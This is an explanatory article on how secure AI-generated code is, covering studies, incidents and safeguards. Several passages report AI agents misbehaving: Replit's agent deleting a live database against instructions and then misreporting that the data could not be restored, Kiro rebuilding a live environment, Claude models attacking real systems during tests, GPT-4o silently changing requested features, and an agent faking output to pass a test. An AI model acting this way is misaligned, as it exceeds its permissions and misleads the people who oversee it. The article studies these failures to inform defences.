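Claude Code accounts for more of the Radar's cases than any other tool, but Zhao attributes this mostly to the signature it leaves. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Developers can also remove signatures, and the makers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that acts on its user's computer, apparently did so. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely vibe-coded, but Zhao's team could confirm only about 20 cases.

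Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-linked vulnerabilities in open-source projects is roughly 400 to 700, five to ten times the Radar's count. He based this on projects like OpenClaw, so the multiplier may be too high for projects whose developers leave signatures in place.

OpenClaw accounts for about 20 of the 74 cases and five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard, so some of the jump in early 2026 probably reflects the attention that security researchers paid to one popular program.

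The choice of signature can greatly change the number of commits found. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. They found 28,154 Claude Code commits up to late 2025 when they looked only for Claude's email address in the author field, and 850,157, about 30 times as many, when they also searched the commit messages. OpenAI's Codex had only 843 detectable commits in the same data, although it opens more pull requests than any other agent in a separate census.

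The Radar checks several kinds of signature, so it avoids the worst of this undercount, but it can still attribute a mistake to the wrong tool, or attribute a person's mistake to a tool. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that developers supply the information in commits themselves and that some tools, such as Claude and Devin, share their names with people. Even a genuine signature shows only that an agent took part in a commit, and a person may have written the faulty line.

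A rising count is also weak evidence that generated code is becoming less secure, because the amount of such code is rising too. Khosravani and Mockus found that the agents they could identify were producing more than 320,000 commits a month. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in a recent month.

People often discover vulnerabilities years after someone wrote the code, so most of the advisories from 2025 and early 2026 probably concern code that is older than Claude Code. The gap between the 4% and the Radar's 0.7% is therefore not evidence that Claude Code writes unusually safe code. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to take code written in the same month by people and by agents, and count the flaws found in each over the next few years. Current agents are too new for anyone to have finished such a study.

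### Code from real ChatGPT conversations

Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, avoided the problem of missing signatures by using code from DevGPT, an existing dataset of ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked to on GitHub and the forum Hacker News. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the code dates from 2023 and 2024.

The researchers ran four scanners on 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C#, which produced 959 alerts. They narrowed the alerts down to 114 files and checked each file by hand. Many alerts were false. For example, some scanners flagged a memory copy because they failed to detect a size check a few lines earlier. After the manual review, 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files remained. The most common types were missing checks on input and writing past the end of a block of memory.

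A vulnerability was confirmed in 2% of the files, far below the 40% in the early Copilot study, which used only security-sensitive tasks. The 2% is a minimum because the researchers usually examined only one file per conversation, and only where at least one scanner had raised an alert. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* also explains that many snippets were incomplete and lacked the surrounding project, which made it hard to judge whether they were safe.

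Of the 56 vulnerabilities, 31 were in code ChatGPT had generated and 25 were in code users had pasted into the conversation. Belozerov and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are about equally likely to be vulnerable, but establishing this would also require the number of snippets of each kind. If 2,000 of the snippets were generated and 315 came from users, the generated code would have about 16 vulnerabilities per thousand snippets and the users' code 79. If those proportions were reversed, the generated code would have a much higher rate than the users' code.

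The split is also unstable. In an earlier round that used only part of the data, the researchers attributed 22 vulnerabilities to ChatGPT and 10 to users. Code that people paste into a chatbot is also a poor sample of human programming, because they often paste it when something is wrong with it.

### Generated and human code in the same projects

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools. The study had no matched set of human-written files, so the figure doesn't show whether generated code has weaknesses more often than human-written code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that most security studies of generated code lack such a baseline.

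Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, were able to make a comparison because they had unusually detailed records. They collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public repositories, whose developers had installed a tool that logs each session and records whether the agent or the person wrote each line. For every commit, the researchers ran the scanner Semgrep on the project before and after the change and counted the differences:

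| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Findings introduced per 1,000 lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Both | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| At least 99% by the agent | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced nearly four times as many findings per line as those written by people. Baumann and colleagues call sessions in which agents write almost all the code "vibe coding", but that doesn't mean nobody read the code. Users objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts, whether or not they were vibe coding.

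The fourfold difference is hard to interpret because the rate across all commits was 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the rate for people alone. If that average covers the same commits, agent-written commits can make up at most about 6% of the added lines, even though they come from 41% of the sessions. Human commits must then be much larger on average. Very large commits often contain copied libraries or data files, which add many lines but may trigger few alerts, so the human rate could look better than it is. Comparing commits of similar size would show how much of the difference remains.

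The findings are scanner alerts, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The sample consists of people who volunteered to publish their sessions, and about 69% of those sessions used Claude Code.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment described. For each piece of generated code, they looked for human code of similar length in the same language and project, from before the project's first AI-marked commit. Matching within a project avoids comparing generated code from a careful project with human code from a careless one.

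The study found only small differences on more than 50 measures of code, and whether generated code had more security problems depended on the programming language. It suggests that developers are using AI carefully in real projects. The sample may overrepresent careful developers, though, since someone who labels a function as generated has at least thought about where it came from.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Mao and colleagues mostly studied ChatGPT code that people had added to existing projects, often a function at a time. Baumann and colleagues found the large difference only where an agent wrote nearly the whole commit. When people and agents both contributed, the rate of flaws was close to the rate for people alone. Human involvement may remove flaws, but developers may also have let agents write whole commits for riskier or less important work.

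*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined "silent" pull requests, which agents opened and maintainers accepted or rejected without discussion. Of these, 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities that a scan found in the project. A typical small change probably has little chance of adding a vulnerability, and a pull request that adds one flaw and removes another also counts as no change. Maintainers were as likely to accept requests that raised the number of vulnerabilities as requests that lowered it.

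Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by AI agents. Even these introduced flaws, often of the same few kinds, including path traversal, injection and the slow regular expressions that newer models also wrote in laboratory tests.

### What companies report about leaked credentials

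Programmers sometimes write credentials (passwords or access keys) directly into their code. Once the code is public, anyone who finds a credential can use it until its owner cancels it.

GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked credentials, scans public commits on GitHub. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* report counted about 29 million newly leaked credentials in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It found leaks in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, against 1.5% of all public commits. A year earlier, the company had reported leaks in 6.4% of repositories that used Copilot, against 4.6% of repositories overall.

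GitGuardian profits from concern about leaks, but its detector checks both groups for the same patterns, so the difference is unlikely to be invented. The cause is less clear. If commits made with Claude Code contain twice as many lines as others, they could leak twice as often without being any worse per line. People who use agents may also build more programs that need keys for paid online services. The figures for all commits include agent-written code that left no signature, which would make the true difference larger than the measured one.

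CodeRabbit, which sells an automatic code reviewer, has published a similar comparison. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), the company found 1.7 times as many issues of all kinds in AI-generated code as in human-written code. CodeRabbit counts as an issue what its own product flags, so its judgment affects this result more than GitGuardian's judgment affects GitGuardian's result.

### Flawed code that reached the public

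Individual incidents show how a flaw gets through and what harm follows, which counts of scanner findings don't. The incidents can't show how often this happens, because reporters and security companies choose the striking cases.

*Lovable, 2025.* Lovable is a service that builds web applications from descriptions in ordinary language. Many of these applications store data in Supabase, an online database that a visitor's browser contacts directly. The browser uses a key that anyone can see, so the data is safe only if the database has rules about which rows each user may read. These rules are easy to forget because the application works without them.

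In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, found that a site built with Lovable was exposing its users' data. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's showcase and found the same problem in 170 of them. The exposed data included names, email addresses, financial details and access keys. These applications lacked a test that requested another user's data and confirmed that the database blocked the request.

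Lovable added a security scan in April, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether rules existed, not whether they worked. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2025-48757. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting their own applications' data. That is a weak defence for a service aimed at people who can't program, since they are the least likely to know such rules exist.

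Programmers made the same mistake before Lovable. In 2024, three security researchers found 916 websites whose Google Firebase databases were open because access rules were wrong or missing, exposing about 125 million user records. Palmer's 10% rate is alarming, but nobody has run the same scan on a comparable set of small handwritten applications.

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network on which AI agents post and people watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a single line of its code. Within days, the security company Wiz found a Supabase key in the site's public code. The database had no access rules, so anyone could use the key to read the whole database and change its contents.

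Wiz reported that the database held 1.5 million keys that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. An attacker could have used the keys to post as any agent on the site. Wiz alerted Moltbook and helped it close the hole within hours. The exposure is certain, but it is not publicly known whether anyone misused the data.

Moltbook lacked the same check that had been missing from the Lovable applications, nearly a year after Palmer's discovery. AI's part in this case is fairly clear because Schlicht had said publicly how he built the site. Wiz sells cloud security and gained publicity from the finding, but Moltbook did not contest it.

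*OpenClaw, 2026.* One of the Radar's cases concerns the part of OpenClaw that accepts instructions through Synology Chat, a chat program. Owners could restrict it to a list of approved senders, but if the list was empty, it accepted instructions from everyone instead of no one. A stranger who could send a message through Synology Chat could therefore give the owner's agent tasks to carry out. The flaw, CVE-2026-31998, affected two releases in February 2026, and the commit that introduced it has Claude Code's signature.

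A functional test with one approved and one unapproved sender would pass. To find the error, someone had to think of the empty list while reading the code or writing tests. People make this error often enough that it has a name, "failing open", so the case doesn't show that agents are more prone to it. The harm was also only potential, as the entry reports no attack.

*Claude Code, 2026.* At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, though the role of generated code in this incident is much less certain. The company published a new version together with a source map, a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct about half a million lines of the original code. Copies spread quickly. Anthropic withdrew the release, said no customer data had leaked, and attributed the mistake to human error in packaging.

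*VibeGuard* treats the leak as a lesson about AI-generated code, partly because the head of Claude Code had said in late 2025 that the tool wrote all his contributions to its code. That doesn't show that the tool wrote the faulty packaging settings, and human developers also publish source maps by accident. *VibeGuard* is more convincing when it argues that a check was missing. The fault was not in the application's code, so neither functional tests nor a scan for insecure code would have found it. A person or an automatic check needed to look at the list of files in the finished package.

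### Harmful commands that an agent ran

In each of those cases, people had time to examine the flawed code before they released it. When an agent runs a command on a live system, the harm can be immediate. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security research, concludes that agents' growing authority, combined with limited oversight, is a more central risk than any single kind of attack. It adds that most defences and benchmarks are still designed for tools that only make suggestions.

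In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent several days building an application with Replit's coding agent and posted about it as he went. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. He lost time and confidence in the product more than data, but someone who believed the message might not have attempted a recovery. Earlier, the agent had filled a database with thousands of invented people.

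Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input. Nothing in the software prevented the agent from changing the live database, which it also used for development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can plan without making changes.

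Companies had learned to keep development and live databases apart because people also delete live databases. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a code hosting company, deleted data from the wrong server while trying to fix a database problem late at night. Several of the company's backup methods turned out not to work, and it permanently lost about six hours of data. A technical barrier would have stopped both the engineer's mistake and the deletion by Replit's agent, which acted against an explicit instruction.

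*Amazon, December 2025.* The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. The agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. This caused a 13-hour interruption in part of China to a service that customers use to track their spending. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame.

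Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said an engineer had broader access than intended, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. It also began requiring a colleague's review before anyone changes live systems. Both accounts can be true, since the access was too broad and a person with the same access might well have chosen a less drastic repair. Outsiders can't tell how likely that was without the detailed logs. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the permissions.

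*Anthropic's security tests, 2026.* The most serious disclosures of late 2026 came from Anthropic, which between July and September described four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the testers believed it was isolated and the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

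The models in these tests were supposed to attack something, which makes the tests unlike an ordinary programmer's request for code. They are still relevant to the risks of running generated commands unchecked, because the testers relied on isolation instead of approving each command. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents only partly to the faulty set-up. It judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

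## Trials of the checks: reviewers, scanners, isolation and proof

### Asking for secure code

The safeguard that takes the least effort is to ask the model for secure code. In *CWEVAL*, which introduced the benchmark of the same name, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to each request saying that the code should be secure and free of vulnerabilities. The table shows single-attempt results without and with this reminder. The last column is calculated from the other two.

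| Model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4% → 75.2% | 44.5% → 48.2% | 41% → 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.8% → 71.6% | 43.2% → 47.1% | 41% → 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% → 68.2% | 35.3% → 36.2% | 50% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.8% → 65.8% | 39.6% → 36.9% | 45% → 44% |

The reminder made working code a little more secure, but every model produced less working code. Llama produced so much less that it ended up with fewer programs that both worked and were secure.

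A model can break a program by adding a defence that is too strict. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which Qwen3-Coder 30B had to store a visitor's settings in a web header. After receiving notes on likely weaknesses, the model wrote a program that blocked dangerous line breaks but accepted only a single language code, so it rejected ordinary values such as "en-US, en; q=0.9".

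Al Mamun and Uddin also tested a current agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, in five sessions on each of 48 CWEval tasks. When they told it only to make sure the code worked, 94.2% of its programs worked and 86.7% both worked and were secure. When they also asked for security, 88.8% worked and 87.9% both worked and were secure. The share of working programs that were insecure therefore fell from about 8% to 1%. They treat the result as a trade of function for security with little overall gain, but it is a good trade for a developer who runs functional tests, because those tests reveal broken programs but not insecure ones.

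The benefit may not carry over to larger projects. The agents in the SusVibes tests had a general reminder about security, and most of their working features still contained the flaw.

Longer instructions have had mixed results. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 424 security-sensitive Python tasks. Given a bare request, the model returned no usable code for 338 of them. A structured prompt with rules on style and format cut that number to 44. The study then added security standards to the prompt, or a warning that hostile users might reach the code.

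The share of programs that at least one of two scanners flagged fell only from 76.3% with the structured prompt to 72.0% with the one that had the warning. Among the findings reported by the scanner Bandit, the high-severity share fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, while the low-severity share rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. Urmi and colleagues conclude that the prompts mostly shifted risk from one kind of weakness to another. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, fewer programs had findings but the high-severity share rose slightly.

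That conclusion may be too pessimistic about GPT-4o. Some of the tasks explicitly require something dangerous, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, so a model that follows the request will trigger the scanners. Bandit also gives a low-severity warning whenever a program imports `subprocess`, which the models used in place of the riskier `os.system`. Some of the extra low-severity findings could therefore come from safer code.

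GPT-4o also departed from the request more often with the security prompts. In a sample of 15 tasks, it removed or replaced an unsafe feature that the request had specified in 3 cases with the structured prompt and in 9 or 10 with the security prompts. It didn't tell the user, so anyone who doesn't read the code could miss the change.

### Models that judge their own code

A developer could ask a model how likely its code is to be secure, and read only the code with a low rating. This works only if the model's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be secure really are.

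In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) generated 36,000 Python programs with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. In a separate request, they asked each model for the probability that its program was secure. They then ran functional tests and attacks on each program.

All three models were overconfident. Only about 14% of GPT-4o mini's programs both worked and withstood the attacks. Another 34% failed despite confidence ratings of at least 80%. Even if the model had rated all of the 14% that highly too, about 70% of its high ratings would have been wrong.

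These figures exaggerate the problem. The models' security ratings were based on the assumption that the code worked, but Siddiq and colleagues counted every broken program as insecure. When they removed the broken programs, the average gap between confidence and the success rate fell by 31% to 39%. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 46 percentage points to 29, which is still far too large for the model's confidence ratings to be reliable.

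In a test on existing projects, the models wrote patches for known vulnerabilities. Between 70% and 83% of their patches failed despite a confident rating, partly because many did not build.

Siddiq and colleagues also had the models repair their own programs when a corrected version of the confidence rating was below 50%. With up to three attempts, the models made at most 2.4% of these programs secure. Two of the three models broke about 70% of the programs that had worked. None of the models fixed any flaw that required replacing an unsafe function, such as one from Python's `pickle` module, which can run hidden code when it loads a saved file. They usually kept the function and added superficial checks around it.

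These models were small or already old when the study came out. Al Mamun and Uddin report much better results with Sonnet 5.5 and a method called SecGent, which checks code by running it instead of asking how confident the model is. It has four steps:

1. A model imagines an insecure solution to the task and uses it to search the CWE catalogue for the five most relevant weaknesses.
2. Before any code exists, a testing agent writes one functional test and one security test.
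3. A coding agent writes the function with the five weaknesses in view but without seeing the tests.
4. If a test fails, the coding agent gets up to two attempts at a repair. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that failed before and doesn't fail one that passed.

The team ran Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of CWEval's 119 tasks and used the benchmark's own tests for the final scores:

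| Method | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 84.7% | 81.2% | 4.1% |
| Second agent as reviewer | 89.9% | 87.9% | 2.2% |
| SecGent without repairs | 90.6% | 89.4% | 1.3% |
| SecGent | 92.8% | 92.1% | 0.8% |

About three quarters of SecGent's 11-point gain in working, secure code comes from programs that previously didn't work. Most of the gain appears before the model makes any repairs, so telling it about relevant weaknesses seems to help more than letting it correct itself.

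If Sonnet 5.5 trained on CWEval's tasks, the results in all four rows are better than they should be, though that wouldn't obviously explain the differences between them. Al Mamun and Uddin have not yet tested the method on whole projects.

### Scanners and generated tests

A scanner takes little effort to run on every change and applies the same rules each time. But its results are a poor basis for declaring code safe, because even good scanners miss many flaws in generated code.

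Scanners work badly on code fragments. Peng and colleagues reran the scanner behind CyberSecEval, an older benchmark, on 1,916 samples it had originally flagged as vulnerable. It flagged only 562 again, because many of the samples had syntax errors or lacked the code they depended on. It is therefore better to scan the complete project than a snippet from a chat.

Some flaws also depend on what a program is for. When Urmi and colleagues read programs that neither of their scanners had flagged, they found some that let users run any database command and others that gave users an interactive Python console. Either could be what an administrator wants or disastrous on a public website, and a scanner cannot determine the intended use.

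Scanner warnings can help a model repair its code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes a study by Yan and colleagues in which models that follow instructions well made better repairs when GPT-4o first explained the warnings to them. It also cites work by Chong and colleagues in which a model that tried to fix its own C code often added new vulnerabilities, so a developer should run the scanner and the tests again after every repair.

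Generated tests can check behaviour that no scanner rule covers, but they can be wrong. Across five models, SecGent accepted 291 repairs because they did better on its generated tests. According to CWEval's tests, only 71 of these repairs turned a failing program into one that was both working and secure, and 11 did the reverse.

One of the 11 came from a task to list the contents of a folder. The generated test wrongly expected the folder's own name to appear in the list. The original program was correct and so failed the test, and the coding agent made it pass by adding a made-up entry with the folder's name. Writing the tests before the code keeps the code's mistakes out of the tests, but it can't prevent a misunderstanding of the task. A person could have caught this error by reading only the tests.

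### Review by people and by other models

The reviewer in the Sonnet 5.5 table was a second agent that judged each program against the task and could send it back, for up to three rounds. It halved the share of working code that was insecure, though that share was already low, at 4%. With four open-weight models, the same set-up lowered the share only from about 29% to 25%. A general review mostly helped the models produce more working code. Reviewers explicitly told to look for vulnerabilities might do better.

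The best figures on false alarms come from Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities in existing open-source software with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real vulnerabilities, so about one in ten was a false alarm. They confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

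That is a very good result for an automatic reviewer, though Anthropic sells the model. It doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the model missed, because nobody knows how many these projects contain. The software was also mostly established code, and a reviewer might do better or worse on code an agent has just written.

Other AI-written reports can be much less reliable. NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* quotes Justin Cappos, who helped develop the format of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automatic security tools. He said the tools had found and patched complex vulnerabilities better than expected, but he called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk". The two accounts are compatible because security firms filter Anthropic's findings before maintainers see them.

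Even accurate reports take time to act on. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (12%). Some of the reports were recent, and some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, its AI reviewer has so far found flaws faster than people have fixed them. A team that adds an AI reviewer to its own project should also expect to spend time on the findings.

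Detection rates for human reviewers are harder to find. In the planted-error experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found 67% of the errors in functions they had never seen before, but those errors were simple and the participants knew to look for them. A reviewer who has to notice a missing access check in a large change has a harder task. But a maintainer who knows the project can ask whether the change should be made, which few automatic reviewers do.

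Livshits, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, objects to using AI to check AI, which he calls "fighting fire with fire". A large program can run in far more ways than any checker can try, and serious vulnerabilities often lie on paths that ordinary use rarely reaches, so a checker that finds nothing may not have reached the flaw. An attacker can also spend months on one target, perhaps with a stronger model, and next year's models may find flaws that today's miss.

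This is a strong argument against treating a clean AI review as a guarantee, but a weaker one against using AI review at all. Human reviewers can't follow every path through the code either, and the confirmed findings show that AI review can remove many vulnerabilities that people had missed. Defenders can also check the code before attackers see it and check it again whenever a better model appears, an advantage to which Livshits gives little weight.

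### Isolation and limited permissions

A sandbox limits the harm code can do when it runs, even if nobody has found its flaws. Siddiq and colleagues ran each generated program in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, with two processors, 512 megabytes of memory, a ten-second time limit and no network access. A program that tried to send out stolen passwords would have no connection to use, and the time limit would stop an endless loop. Al Mamun and Uddin used a fresh container for every run, so damage from one program couldn't affect the next.

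Coding agents need more freedom than that. They may need to download packages, read documentation or use a database, and each exception gives faulty code something it can damage. The sandbox can also fail if someone sets it up wrongly, as happened in Anthropic's security tests. Limited permissions are a useful second barrier, because an agent whose password only lets it read a database can't delete the database, whatever commands it runs.

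The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong. It also suggests they consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies recommend using agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, without broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

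The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and advises organisations to start by deciding how much autonomy a system needs.

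None of this makes the code safe to release. In the online shop, a sandbox could stop the agent from damaging the developer's laptop while it builds the invoice page. But the finished page still has to read real invoices and send them to customers. If it doesn't check who owns an invoice, it will have the same flaw on the public server as in the sandbox.

Permissions can still help after release if something outside the generated code enforces them. Database access rules can block a page's request for another customer's invoice, but the exposed Lovable applications and Moltbook lacked such rules. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC is interested in the broader approach of using fixed technical limits to contain code that proves unsafe.

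### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof, unlike a test, can cover every input within a stated range. Someone writes the desired property in a precise mathematical language, and a person or a model then writes a proof that the program has that property. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

Language models suit the work of writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker rejects an invalid proof, so the model must try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer the proven code to handwritten code.

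Writing proofs used to make formal verification too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, so only a machine could check them.

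Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed, and it had to fix some of them before it could complete a proof. For comparison, experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system, though they proved much more about it.

The exact guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that send input to the libraries. For any input below 64 megabytes, each program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This is much stronger than testing, which could never try all those inputs. It rules out some of the most dangerous flaws in C programs, but only under certain conditions:

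- The proofs cover only the parts of a library that the 239 programs reach.
- They assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers use other processors, which need a different compiled version of the code.
- They don't show that the output is correct. A library that always returned an empty file could satisfy the same property.

The last condition matters most for ordinary applications. An invoice page can finish normally every time and still send one customer's invoice to another. To rule this out, somebody has to specify, correctly, that customers may see only their own invoices. Such rules differ from shop to shop, whereas "never crashes" is the same for every library, which probably helped Claude to work on so many.

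Livshits doubts that proof fits the habits of vibe coding. He describes Astrogator, a system that turns a user's request into a precise statement for the user to confirm, then checks generated code against it. In a trial with 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. A person still has to approve the statement and deal with the cases the system can't settle. Developers who accept every code change without reading it may well approve the statement without reading it too.

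He would rather build security rules into code generation so that, for example, a model cannot produce an array access without a bounds check. This could prevent many memory errors and injection flaws, which often need only a one-line or two-line fix. It would do little to prevent missing access checks, because no general rule determines who should see an invoice.

### Releasing code that nobody has read

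Some developers, including Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison, already release code they have not read in full.

One argument for relying less on human review is that it takes time and reviewers miss flaws. A tired reviewer with forty changes to approve may add very little, whereas automatic checks run the same way on every change. If those checks are strong, the effort might be better spent on more tests, clearer specifications or tighter permissions.

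The stakes also vary widely. A mistake in a tool that one person uses to sort copies of holiday photos does almost no harm. Many online services can also release a change to a few users and restore the previous version within minutes if something breaks. In these cases, reading the code carefully could take more effort than the mistakes it prevents would justify.

Handwritten software isn't a high standard either. In a March 2026 speech reported by The Record, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable" and said that disrupting it was a huge opportunity. He added that AI coding tools must be designed not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities.

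The opposing case is strongest for software that handles other people's data, because restoring an old version can repair a broken page but can't take back private messages that a stranger has already copied. A leak may also cause no error that would prompt anyone to restore the old version. Users of Steinberger's OpenClaw had to rely on outsiders to find flaws after its release.

Adding more automatic checks may help less than it seems to. Suppose a scanner, a generated test and an AI reviewer each miss 20% of flaws. Only 0.8% of flaws get past all three if their misses are independent, but 20% do if they all miss the same ones. The real figure is probably in between, and some evidence suggests that a model's failures repeat. When Al Mamun and Uddin asked Claude Code only for working code, it failed in all five sessions to produce a secure solution to the same 6 of the 48 tasks. A reviewer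 built on the same model could easily miss the same flaws.

In March, the NCSC said in a blog post published with Horne's speech that AI-generated code posed "intolerable risks" for many organisations (quoted in ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*). Models have improved since then, but the August advice still recommends human oversight of agents.

For now, releasing code that no one has read is reasonable when a failure would do little harm and be easy to notice and undo, or when safeguards outside the code would limit the damage. The invoice page, as the developer first requested it, meets none of these conditions. If the shop's database blocked access to other customers' invoices, and someone had tested that block, the main risk of releasing the page's code unread would be a broken page rather than a leak.
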